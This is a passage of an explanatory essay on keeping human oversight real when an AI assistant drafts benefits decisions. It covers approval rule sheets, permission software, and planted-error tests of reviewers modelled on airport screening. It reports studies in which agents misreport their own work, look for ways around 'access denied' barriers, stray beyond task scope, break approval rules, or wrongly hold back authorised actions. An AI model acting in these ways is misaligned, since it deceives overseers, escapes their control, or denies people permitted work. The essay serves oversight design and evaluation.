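The best reply to Green is that legal duties also determine who has to answer for a system and what records they must keep, even if officers catch few errors. Article 26 makes the office responsible for providing competent, supported overseers, so a council that gave its officer 300 files a day couldn't simply blame her for missing something. The CJEU stressed in SCHUFA that an organisation must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully. In the UK, the ICO wants organisations to record how the person was involved in each decision.

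Such records can expose failures of oversight. If the log shows that the officer approved forty refusals in ten minutes, a claimant's lawyer can argue that the officer didn't properly review them. Without a duty to keep the log, the office might have only the signed letters. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns organisations preparing for Article 26 that an organisational chart isn't enough to show who oversees a system.

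This reply seems right about responsibility but only partly right about evidence. A log of clicks shows when she approved a letter and perhaps which documents she opened, but she can add a note like "all evidence considered" in seconds, and it may mean nothing. Someone also has to examine the records and act on them. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody has explained who the AI Act's overseer is or how to enforce the requirement.

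Enforcement is also slow. OQ complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU to rule, and her case then had to return to Wiesbaden. A claimant without heating can't wait that long, so the duties help her mainly if they lead the office to find its own errors before she has to sue.

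## Writing the division of roles down

The law leaves most of the detail to the office. Suppose the benefits office adopts a one-line rule: "An officer must approve every refusal." The assistant could still pay £40 to someone who asked for £100, because that isn't a refusal. Staff wouldn't know who approves a letter when the usual officer is ill, what she has to read first, or what happens to a letter she never opens. A usable rule has to settle eight things:

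1. The action. Staff and software should classify the same cases in the same way. "Refuse a claim, or pay less than the claimant asked for" covers the £40 award.
2. Who may propose it.
3. Who may approve it, including a deputy.
4. What the approver must see before she can answer. Without this, a click is enough to comply.
5. The deadline, and when the clock starts.
6. The default on silence.
7. The escalation route, for cases the approver can't settle or has a personal stake in.
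8. The record: who answered, when, why, and which version of the document they saw.

### Instructions, settings and procedure

The office can put a rule in the instructions the model reads before each task, in the software that carries out the model's tool calls, or in the procedures staff follow.

Instructions are easy to write, and they can express rules that need judgement, such as "don't make a claimant's evidence sound weaker than it is", but the model may misapply them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" requests, because they guide a model without guaranteeing its behaviour.

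*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested written approval rules on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security team. Two models drafted response plans for an analyst to review. Some actions, such as restoring a computer, needed approval. When the researchers added the approval rules to the prompt, the share of plans that broke them fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

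Under this strict measure, a plan broke the rules if it included a restricted action with no approval on file, even if the model expected the analyst to approve the action after reading the plan. But the same text still led one model to break the rules more often and another less often. An office therefore can't know what an instruction does until it tests the model it uses, and it should test again whenever it changes models. A simple program did much better, removing all 466 unapproved actions, none of which matched a step in the analysts' own records.

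A model can also be given a rule but lack the facts to apply it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), models received an organisation's rules but not the facts about particular people and files needed to follow them. Adding the rules cut violations from 95.3% of risky cases to 40.7%. A benefits assistant told never to write to a claimant's former partner could still do so if nothing in the file identifies him.

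Permission settings work regardless of how the model reasons. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small programs that check a tool call against the database before the call runs. On a benchmark, they improved both safety and task success, because the calls they blocked would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that automatically turns written policies into such checks and verifies the extracted rules before the software enforces them. Software can enforce only what it can check, so it can confirm that an officer approved a letter but not that she thought about it.

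The office uses procedure to appoint a deputy, limit the number of files per day and decide who may change the software's settings. Procedure works only if people follow it, and Barbieri and colleagues cite research in which security analysts systematically departed from their written playbooks.

| Failure | Instructions to the model | Permission settings | Office procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends a refusal nobody approved | Make it less likely | Prevent it, if every letter passes the check | Can only find it afterwards |
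| The summary omits a consultant's letter | Make it less likely | Can list unopened documents, but can't judge which matter | Can have the officer read some files in full |
| The officer approves without reading | No effect | Can require a written reason, but not a thoughtful one | Can give her enough time and training |
| The officer is away | No effect | Can pass the file on at a set time | Has to appoint someone to receive it |
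| A manager loosens the rules to clear a backlog | No effect | Can require a second person's approval | Can forbid it, if others are willing to object |

*From Alignment to Access Control* recommends using software to strictly enforce any rule that is concrete enough, and using less certain methods only for vague rules. That seems right, although many rules belong in more than one place. If the rule is "only an officer may refuse a claim", the software should block unapproved refusal letters, the procedure should name the officer, and an instruction can keep the assistant from trying to send letters that would be blocked.

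### Adjudicating a draft and taking advice

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, October 2026) sets out a formal framework for recording how AI takes part in safety-critical work. The framework divides a workflow into units and records each unit's requirement, a version of the requirement that software can check (if one exists), how AI takes part, how the AI's output is accepted, a fallback, the supporting evidence and what the arrangement guarantees. If the evidence for a unit is incomplete, people do that unit without AI.

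For some units, a software check or a statistical test decides whether to accept the AI's output. Others keep an established tool or use no AI. The remaining class is work reserved for human judgement, where a result goes out only through a recorded act of an identified, authorised person. AI can take part in this class in two ways:

- **Adjudicate:** AI drafts the product, which becomes official only when the person explicitly accepts it, perhaps after changing it.
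- **Assist:** the person produces the decision. The AI's material stays labelled as advice and never becomes the decision itself.

The benefits officer adjudicates when she edits and sends a refusal letter that the assistant drafted. She is assisted when she reads the documents, decides the claim and writes down her reasons, with the assistant's note on the income rules to consult. For a single refusal, the office could use assistance for the decision and adjudication for the wording of the letter.

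Tan calls the resulting guarantee authorised human release. Under adjudication, no AI product goes out without an authorised person's recorded acceptance. Under assistance, an authorised person makes the decision. The record must also include her reasons, the evidence she consulted and what the AI contributed. Tan says this is a guarantee about procedure: "Human authority does not imply human correctness". A claimant learns who released the decision, but not how likely it is to be right or whether the officer would have done better without the assistant.

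Where a check decides what to accept, Tan can derive something about accuracy. Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that the check accepts, and *q* the existing process's error rate on those same cases. Let *η* be the share of accepted outputs that break the formal rule, and *γ* the share that satisfy the formal rule but miss the real requirement. If the fallback handles rejected cases as well as the existing process would, the gain in accuracy is at least

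*a*(*q* − *η* − *γ*)

Suppose software accepts 80% of the assistant's award calculations, and officers working by hand would get 5% of those wrong. If no accepted calculation breaks the formal rule but 2% miss what the regulations really require, accuracy rises by 0.8 × (5 − 0 − 2), or 2.4 percentage points. Tan offers no such formula for adjudication, because nothing in the record limits how often a person accepts a bad draft. That person's judgement may also be worse than usual after seeing the draft.

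Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. Six units used established tools and ten relied on human judgement, as adjudication in four and as assistance in six. An AI-generated design passed all 23 software checks at the first attempt. The calculated stress in one part was only about half the permitted level, but it changed by 25.9% when the simulation used a finer grid, and the limit set in advance was 5%. The software therefore did not issue a pass and left the decision to the engineer.

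The rule was incomplete even though Tan had approved it beforehand. It covered an unreliable peak in stress where the wing section was clamped, but another appeared at the tip. A benefits office could make the same mistake by approving a savings limit that doesn't account for money held for a relative. The study shows that someone can follow the framework, but not that it improves decisions, because Tan ran it once and made all the judgements personally.

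### An approval with three endings

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that checks an agent's actions against written policies. Its authors work for SuperAgentX AI, and the paper is mainly a design. The software describes each request by who is asking, what they want to do, what it affects and the circumstances. It then returns "allow", "deny" or "approve", where "approve" means the action has to wait for a person.

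The action continues if the person approves it and ends if she rejects it. If she doesn't answer in time, the software ends the action or holds it, depending on the organisation's settings, but never continues it without her approval. The software doesn't pass requests to a deputy, so an office that needs this would have to add it.

The software also denies any action that no policy covers. If policies conflict, "deny" overrides "approve", and "approve" overrides "allow". However, in the more detailed account of conflicts, numerical priority comes before this order, so a high-priority "allow" could override a "deny". An office using this design would have to control who sets priorities as carefully as it controls who approves refusals.

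Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives developers working code for similar approvals. A task can wait for months without keeping the agent running. The examples include a seven-day limit, a reminder after four hours and escalation to a manager after 24. Cloudflare advises showing the approver exactly what an action will do, including all its inputs.

The code also shows how parts of a rule can get lost when it is turned into software. The sample record accepts only "approved" or "rejected", so it can't record a timeout, and it allows the reason to be blank. The sample approval button records the approver as "admin", whoever clicks it. The escalation step only prints a message. Developers are meant to replace these placeholders, but an office that copied them unchanged couldn't tell from its log who had approved a refusal.

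### Authority in one direction

An agent can be allowed to take one action alone but need human approval for a related action where a mistake is harder to undo. In one of Raghav and colleagues' examples, a bank's agent may put a suspicious transaction on temporary hold, but needs a fraud officer's approval to reject it permanently or block the account. In another, an agent at a gas terminal may stop a transfer when it detects a leak, but needs a supervisor's approval to restart it.

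Nowak applies a similar rule to humanitarian aid. The system may build a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". If it queues a household by mistake, a reviewer spends some time on the case, whereas a wrong rejection can leave a family without aid.

When money is short, though, leaving a household out of the queue can amount to refusing it help. Nowak tested the system on 400,000 invented households, of which 272,508 had unmet needs. A $12 million budget paid for plans for 109,650 of them. Any method would have left many households without help on that budget, but the planner also passed over 616 of the 1,000 households that the model itself ranked highest on moral grounds. It chose plans that met the most need per dollar, and the households it passed over generally cost more to support, often because they were larger.

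The system had rejected nobody, but a reviewer who read only the proposed plans wouldn't see those 616 households. The rule must therefore also require that the reviewer can see who has been left out of the queue and add them to it.

Letting the benefits assistant grant claims but never refuse them would stop it from wrongly refusing a claim, which can cost someone their home. But it would break the office's present rule that only a person may grant a claim, and wrong grants would use up money that other claimants need. The officer would also see only the claims the assistant hadn't granted, and might start to treat a claim's arrival on her desk as evidence against it. A safer use of the idea is to set the defaults so that a claim is never refused, reduced or closed because someone fails to respond.

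### A rule sheet for the benefits office

The sheet below covers eight actions. The assistant may not take any action that isn't on it.

| Action | Who may propose | Who may approve | What the approver must see | Deadline | If nobody answers | Escalation route | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a claimant for a document | Assistant | Nobody in advance; the officer can withdraw the request | A daily list of requests | Next working day | The request stands | To the officer, if the claimant can't supply it | Request, dates and reply |
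| Order the queue | Assistant | Nobody in advance; the officer can reorder it | Every open claim, its deadline and the reason for its place | Claims reach her five working days before they are due; urgent ones at once | The order stands, up to the maximum holding time | To the deputy, if an urgent claim stays unopened | When each file was ready, when she opened it and why it waited |
| Grant a claim in full | Assistant | Officer | All documents, with unused ones marked; the four lawful outcomes; everything her approval will trigger | Two working days | Hold, then pass to the deputy | To the manager, if the claim is unusual | Approver, reasons and version approved |
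| Refuse, pay less or offer a loan | Officer, who records her reasons before seeing a draft | Officer | As for a grant, plus the claimant's own account | Two working days | Hold, then pass to the deputy | To the manager, if the rules are unclear | First view, final reasons and AI-drafted text |
| Pay a week's rent to prevent an eviction | Assistant | Officer, deputy or manager | Eviction notice and landlord's details | Last payment run before the eviction | Pay, and review the next working day | To each approver in turn | Notice, attempts to reach people, later review |
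| Report suspected fraud | Officer; the assistant may only flag it to her | Officer | The evidence and the claimant's explanation | Ten working days | No report; the claim continues | To the auditor, if the flag concerns an officer | Evidence and reasons, whether or not she reports it |
| Close an application | Assistant | Officer, separately from any other approval | What the claimant would lose, and whether she could reapply | Five working days | It stays open | To the manager, if the claimant objects | Reason and notice to the claimant |
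| Change these rules or the software's settings | Officer or manager | Manager and auditor together | Old and new versions, and their effect on past claims | None | The old version stays | To the council's lawyers, if the change may be unlawful | Both versions, approvers and date |

If a claim arrives five working days before a decision is due, the officer has two days to decide it, her deputy has the next two, and the manager has the last one. Only days when the approver is at work count.

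### Harmless steps that settle a claim

The sheet still handles some cases badly. Suppose a woman with a lung condition applies for help with heating, and the office has 20 working days to decide. The assistant asks her for a payslip on day 1, more bank statements on day 5 and a letter from her landlord on day 9. She is in hospital and doesn't reply. The assistant marks her evidence as incomplete and ranks her claim below the complete ones. The officer receives it on day 15, sees three unanswered requests and refuses it for lack of evidence.

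Every step followed the sheet. The officer could have withdrawn any of the requests, but they appeared on different days in long lists of similar requests. A permission check that examines one tool call at a time would have allowed them all. Tan acknowledges that the engineering framework has the same limit, since sound records for the separate units don't guarantee that the whole workflow is sound.

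Telling the assistant to consider the combined effect of its steps probably isn't enough. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested whether seven models followed rules about whole sequences of tool calls, and all of them did worst at keeping the overall order right. The office should therefore have software track each claim's history, and add three rules to the sheet:

- If a request goes unanswered for four working days, the software blocks further requests and sends the claim to the officer.
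- A missing document never lowers a claim's place in the queue.
- The officer can't refuse a claim for missing evidence until someone has tried to reach the claimant by phone on two different days.

The claim now reaches her on day 5, with 15 working days left to find out that the claimant is in hospital. How the software blocks a request also matters. In *AgentLTL*, blocking a forbidden step and warning the agent improved compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the task was the worst setting for four of them, because the agent couldn't recover. The software should therefore tell the assistant why it can't send another request, and let it carry on preparing the rest of the file.

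These rules will send the officer some claims from people who are merely slow to reply. They also won't catch a harmful series of steps that nobody in the office has thought of.

### An approval that outlives the facts

Suppose the officer approves £100 a week at ten in the morning. At two, the claimant sends a new payslip. The assistant recalculates the award as £80, corrects the letter and sends both before the four o'clock payment run. The software finds the officer's approval on the claim and lets the new award and letter through. The claimant receives an £80 award that no person decided on, and the log shows that the officer approved it.

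To prevent this, the office can attach each approval to the exact letter, amount and documents the officer saw. Software can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file does. Tan used hashes to confirm that the study's fixed inputs hadn't changed during the analysis. The assistant could then send only the approved version, and any other version would need a new approval.

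The office still has to decide what happens to the approved version when new evidence arrives. If every new document stopped it, a late payslip could hold up a rent payment until after an eviction. The answer can depend on who would be harmed by a mistake. An approved payment should go out, because an overpayment of £20 does little harm, and the payslip should go to the officer so that she can adjust later weeks. An approved refusal should wait until she has read the new document, since it may be the consultant's letter.

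## Checking that people really hold the powers reserved to them

The benefits office can follow every line of its rule sheet and still have an officer who clicks yes to whatever arrives. To find out whether she really holds the powers reserved to her, it has to answer three questions:

1. Did the assistant stay within its role?
2. Did the officer have a real chance to decide?
3. Did her review change anything for the better?

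Checking these powers requires separate evidence that the assistant acts only with approval, that the officer has enough time and information to decide, and that the officer's involvement doesn't make the decisions worse. An assistant that never sends an unapproved letter may still deliver every file ten minutes before its deadline. Even with five days and all the documents, an officer may make the decisions worse.

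### Logs, and records of who wrote what

The basic evidence of the assistant's role is a log of every tool call, showing which documents the assistant opened, which actions it requested and who approved each action. The software that runs the tools should write this log, because agents sometimes misreport their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading final reports, such as false claims to have run a check. On these tasks, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misreported four times as often as Astra. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, but only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

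A log with no forbidden actions can mean that the assistant behaved well or that the check never ran. To find out which, the office can occasionally submit a forbidden request itself, such as an unapproved refusal to an invented claimant, and confirm that the software blocks it. The log also won't show that the assistant never opened a consultant's letter, so someone has to compare the documents the assistant opened with those the office received.

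The software can record which text came from AI by saving each draft as the officer received it and each letter as she sent it. How much she edited is a poor guide to whose reasons the letter gives, so it is more useful to compare the reason she recorded before seeing the draft with the reason in the final letter. Tan adds that having a person review everything doesn't by itself record what the reviewer checked, or against which requirement, so the office should save that too.

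### Tests of whether agents ask first

A test can put the assistant in situations that rarely arise and so may not appear in its logs. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent is about to move an image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, in one version and to delete it permanently in the other.

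Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. But when Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks to carry out with simulated tools, all ten models asked the user less often than they had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements and 4.2% of its tasks. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the tasks never mentioned permission. The lesson for the office is to test the assistant with its tools as well as ask it what it would do.

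High agreement with human labels can also mislead. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it agreed with the three student annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so the features that should have mattered had little effect on it.

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) seems to find the opposite problem. Across 30 model set-ups and 106 workplace scenarios, models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed only 1.0% of unsafe ones. However, the models in this benchmark also judged proposed actions, the setting in which Pochampally found models more cautious. The rate of wrongly allowed unsafe actions may therefore be higher than 1.0% for agents at work.

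One pair of scenarios resembles the benefits office's work. In the first, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has called unlawful, and every set-up held the notices back. In the second, there is one notice, for 2,840 Australian dollars, and it has passed every legal check. 24 of the 30 set-ups still held it back, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. Holding it back would be correct in an office where only a person may issue such a notice, so the office has to score its assistant against its own rule sheet.

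Written rules do help. Three of Pochampally's models made the right choice in 97.3–100% of cases when an explicit policy settled the matter. OpenAI tested a similar policy that told the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The tests took place in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. Ambiguous instructions made mistakes likely, but the model always had a safe option.

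| Share of tasks with an unintended outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, any kind | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use. Even so, an office that pays claimants would need a software gate as well as a policy. In a separate test, Astra looked for a way around a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. An assistant that does this might also try to get around an officer's refusal.

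Test results also apply only to the version tested, and an office that tested its assistant in the summer could be running a different version by Christmas. In September, OpenAI declined to release its next Astra model because the agent hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). By November it had published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for newer models.

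### Whether the officer could have said no

To show that the officer had a real chance to decide, the office needs records of what she saw, when it arrived, how long she had it open and what happened when she refused something.

| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | Whether the consultant's letter was available to her | She may not have opened the letter, or may have missed it among forty other documents |
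| When the file arrived | How long she had before the deadline | Five days are worth little if 200 other files arrived with it |
| How long the file was open | Whether she could have read it | She may have been at lunch |
| What happened after refusals | Whether saying no had any effect | There may be too few refusals to judge from |

The time a file was open is much better evidence that the approver didn't review it than that she did. If she approved a four-page file eight seconds after opening it, she didn't read it then, although she may have read it the day before. If the file was open for twenty minutes, she may have studied it or been on the phone.

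A refusal rate is weak evidence of whether officers could realistically refuse. Officers may refuse 1% of letters because the drafts are good, or because every refusal means half an hour of extra work and a conversation with the manager. To find out, the office can instruct several officers to refuse a test letter and compare how long that takes with how long approving it takes. It should also check how often refused letters came back unchanged, and how often a manager overruled the officer.

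The record should include the assistant's question as well as the person's answer. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to 227 questions from agents, but 107 of them were more than requests for permission. In some, the agent offered an alternative, and in others it asked when to act. If the assistant asks "Shall I send the refusal today, or wait for the payslip?", a "yes" in the log doesn't show which option the officer agreed to.

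### What a 97% approval rate hides

Suppose three officers each receive 1,000 draft letters and approve 970.

- The first officer's assistant got 30 letters wrong, and she stopped exactly those 30.
- The second officer's assistant also got 30 wrong, but she sent back 30 letters for spelling mistakes and never considered the claims. By chance, she stopped about 1 of the 30 wrong ones.
- The third officer's assistant got everything right, so she was wrong to reject 30 letters.

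All three have an approval rate of 97%, but the first removed every error, the second removed almost none and the third created 30 new ones. An officer who approves everything unread could also lower her rate to 97% by rejecting one letter in 33 at random.

A planted-error test can separate the first two officers. If the office slips 60 letters it knows are wrong into each officer's queue, the first should stop nearly all of them and the second about 2. Anthropic's study of permission prompts used a similar method, and its 13.6% catch rate could not have been guessed from users' 97% approval rate.

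The office also needs letters it knows to be correct, so that it can measure how often an officer overturns correct letters and tell the third officer from the first. In the earlier illustration, 5 letters in 100 were wrong and the officer overturned 2% of the 95 correct ones, adding 1.9 errors. Her review therefore reduces total errors only if she stops more than 1.9 of the 5 wrong letters, or 38%. The office can estimate the share of letters that are wrong, 5% in this illustration, by having experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again from the original documents.

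### How much sixty planted errors can prove

An officer who stops all 60 planted errors hasn't shown that she never misses one. If her true miss rate is *m*, the chance that she catches *n* errors in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three, which Tan cites for testing AI outputs, works equally well for testing reviewers. A reviewer who catches all 60 planted errors could still have a miss rate of about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 planted errors with no misses.

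If she misses some, the range is wider. An officer who stops 48 of 60 has a measured catch rate of 80%, and her true rate probably lies between about 68% and 88%, which is enough to show that she is above the 38% she needs. If she stops 25, her true rate could be on either side of 38%.

Both calculations assume that the planted errors are like the real ones and that her chance of catching them stays the same. Testing her with sixty wrong sums doesn't show whether she would notice that a consultant's letter was missing. The test therefore needs several kinds of error, preferably copied from decisions that claimants successfully appealed. It should use invented claimants, so that no real person waits while she reviews a fake file, and the software has to stop any planted letter she approves from being sent.

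### False threats in real luggage

Airports have used planted errors for decades. Security screeners look at X-ray images of bags, and a system called threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into some of them, usually 1–4%. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake.

Projecting fake threats onto X-ray images also makes airport screeners more alert, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and almost no real passenger carries a bomb. Planted errors might do the same for an officer who finds one bad letter a week. If so, her score would describe her performance while the tests continue, and her performance could fall if the office stopped them.

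*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find how many images it takes to tell whether a screener's score reflects skill or luck. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores between people that reflects real differences in skill.

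About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. More images were needed as screeners improved. Reaching 0.7 took 93 images in the first six months but 189 in the last six, because most screeners were scoring so well that their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

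These numbers would be hard for a benefits office to match. If an officer handles 40 letters a day and 3% contain a planted error, she sees 1.2 planted errors a day. At that rate, she would need ten weeks to see 60 and about eight months to see 214. A small office could pool its officers' results to learn whether review works there, but it shouldn't discipline anyone over a score from the first few weeks.

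Buser and colleagues also checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on these tests, so the scores reflect an ability to detect real items. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the planted images. An office should likewise expect its officers to catch fewer real errors than planted ones. The screening data don't cover false alarms, because the system didn't record which ordinary bags screeners had stopped by mistake.

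Unrealistic planted images are one possible reason for the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), an experiment with 83 screeners, the same researchers found that threats lying at an odd angle were easier to spot, but estimated that correcting the angles would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

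The problem could be worse with letters. If a manager creates an error by changing £100 to £40 in the letter, an officer who compares it with the summary will notice, because the summary still shows £100. If the assistant misreads a payslip, the same error runs through the summary, recommendation and letter, so comparing them won't reveal it.

Reviewers who know about a test may also behave differently. The screeners knew the system was monitoring them, but still missed some planted threats. In an office, someone worried about her score might refuse every doubtful letter, which would raise her catch rate but harm claimants. This is another reason to include letters known to be right. She might also relax once the software tells her that a bad letter was a test. At the airport, screeners had to examine the bag again with the fake threat removed, and an officer who catches a planted error still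 has to read the next file properly.

Secret tests can damage trust between officers and managers, especially if scores affect pay. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score too low. The office should tell staff that it plants errors, without saying when, and use the early results to adjust workloads before using them to judge people.

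Planted errors can also show when reviewers get tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes. To prevent such declines, the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image inspection, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. Casework differs from watching a stream of X-rays, so the office would have to find its own limit by comparing catch rates early and late in the day.

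### The officer, the assistant and the two together

A planted-error test measures how well the officer reviews. To learn whether the whole arrangement works well, the office has to compare it with the alternatives. It could take 200 past claims and have two experienced officers agree on the right answer to each from the full file. It could then collect three sets of decisions on those claims: from officers without the assistant, the assistant alone, and officers working with the assistant. No officer should decide the same claim twice.

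Suppose officers alone get 12% wrong, the assistant alone gets 5% wrong, and officers using the assistant get 6% wrong. An office that compared only the first and last figures would report that the assistant had halved its errors. This would be true, but the officers' involvement would also have made the assistant's decisions slightly worse. (With 200 claims, the difference between 5% and 6% could easily be chance, so the office would need a larger sample before acting on it.)

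That pattern is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit that puts different tasks on one scale. But where a study had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

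Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that second comparison, so most of this research cannot show whether people help the AI, which is what an office relying on human review needs to know. It can only show whether AI helps people. The test is also strict, because the better of two measured scores is often partly due to luck, and a pair that is truly just as good will tend to score slightly lower.

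Results varied widely around the average. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis covered 370 results, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat the better partner by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while content creation showed gains. Deciding claims is a decision task, and the assistant is probably better at some parts of it, so the benefits office is in the group where the combination did worse.

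In the 2026 analysis, people and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. But the finding makes sense, because an officer who phones the claimant adds information that the assistant doesn't have, whereas one who rereads its sums mostly repeats its work.

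### If the review adds nothing

If the officer catches few errors, the office should first find out why. It could give her fewer files, more time or the original documents, then repeat the test. If her catch rate rises from 20% to 60%, the workload was the problem, and the office has evidence for keeping it lower.

If better conditions don't help, the office should look at where the officer makes decisions worse. AMIE's reviewers lowered the quality of more diagnoses than they improved, yet their edits helped with follow-up care. The officer may similarly make decisions worse when she recalculates entitlements but improve them when she judges hardship. If so, the office could leave the arithmetic to tested software and require a second look before anyone overrides it.

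When the law or the office's own rules reserve a decision to a person, the office can't remove her, and accountability may justify her review even if she catches no errors. But if she catches none, the office should stop describing her review as protection against mistakes and pay for other protection, such as software that compares every letter with its source documents or a monthly audit of randomly chosen claims. It should also give her enough time to understand the refusals she signs.

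Where no rule requires human review, the office can have her check only a sample, much as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. It should first measure what full review was catching, and it should keep planting errors in the sample. If the assistant makes too many serious mistakes whether or not she reviews its work, the office should stop using it for those claims. Adding a second reviewer who works from the same page would probably fail in the same way and double the cost of review.
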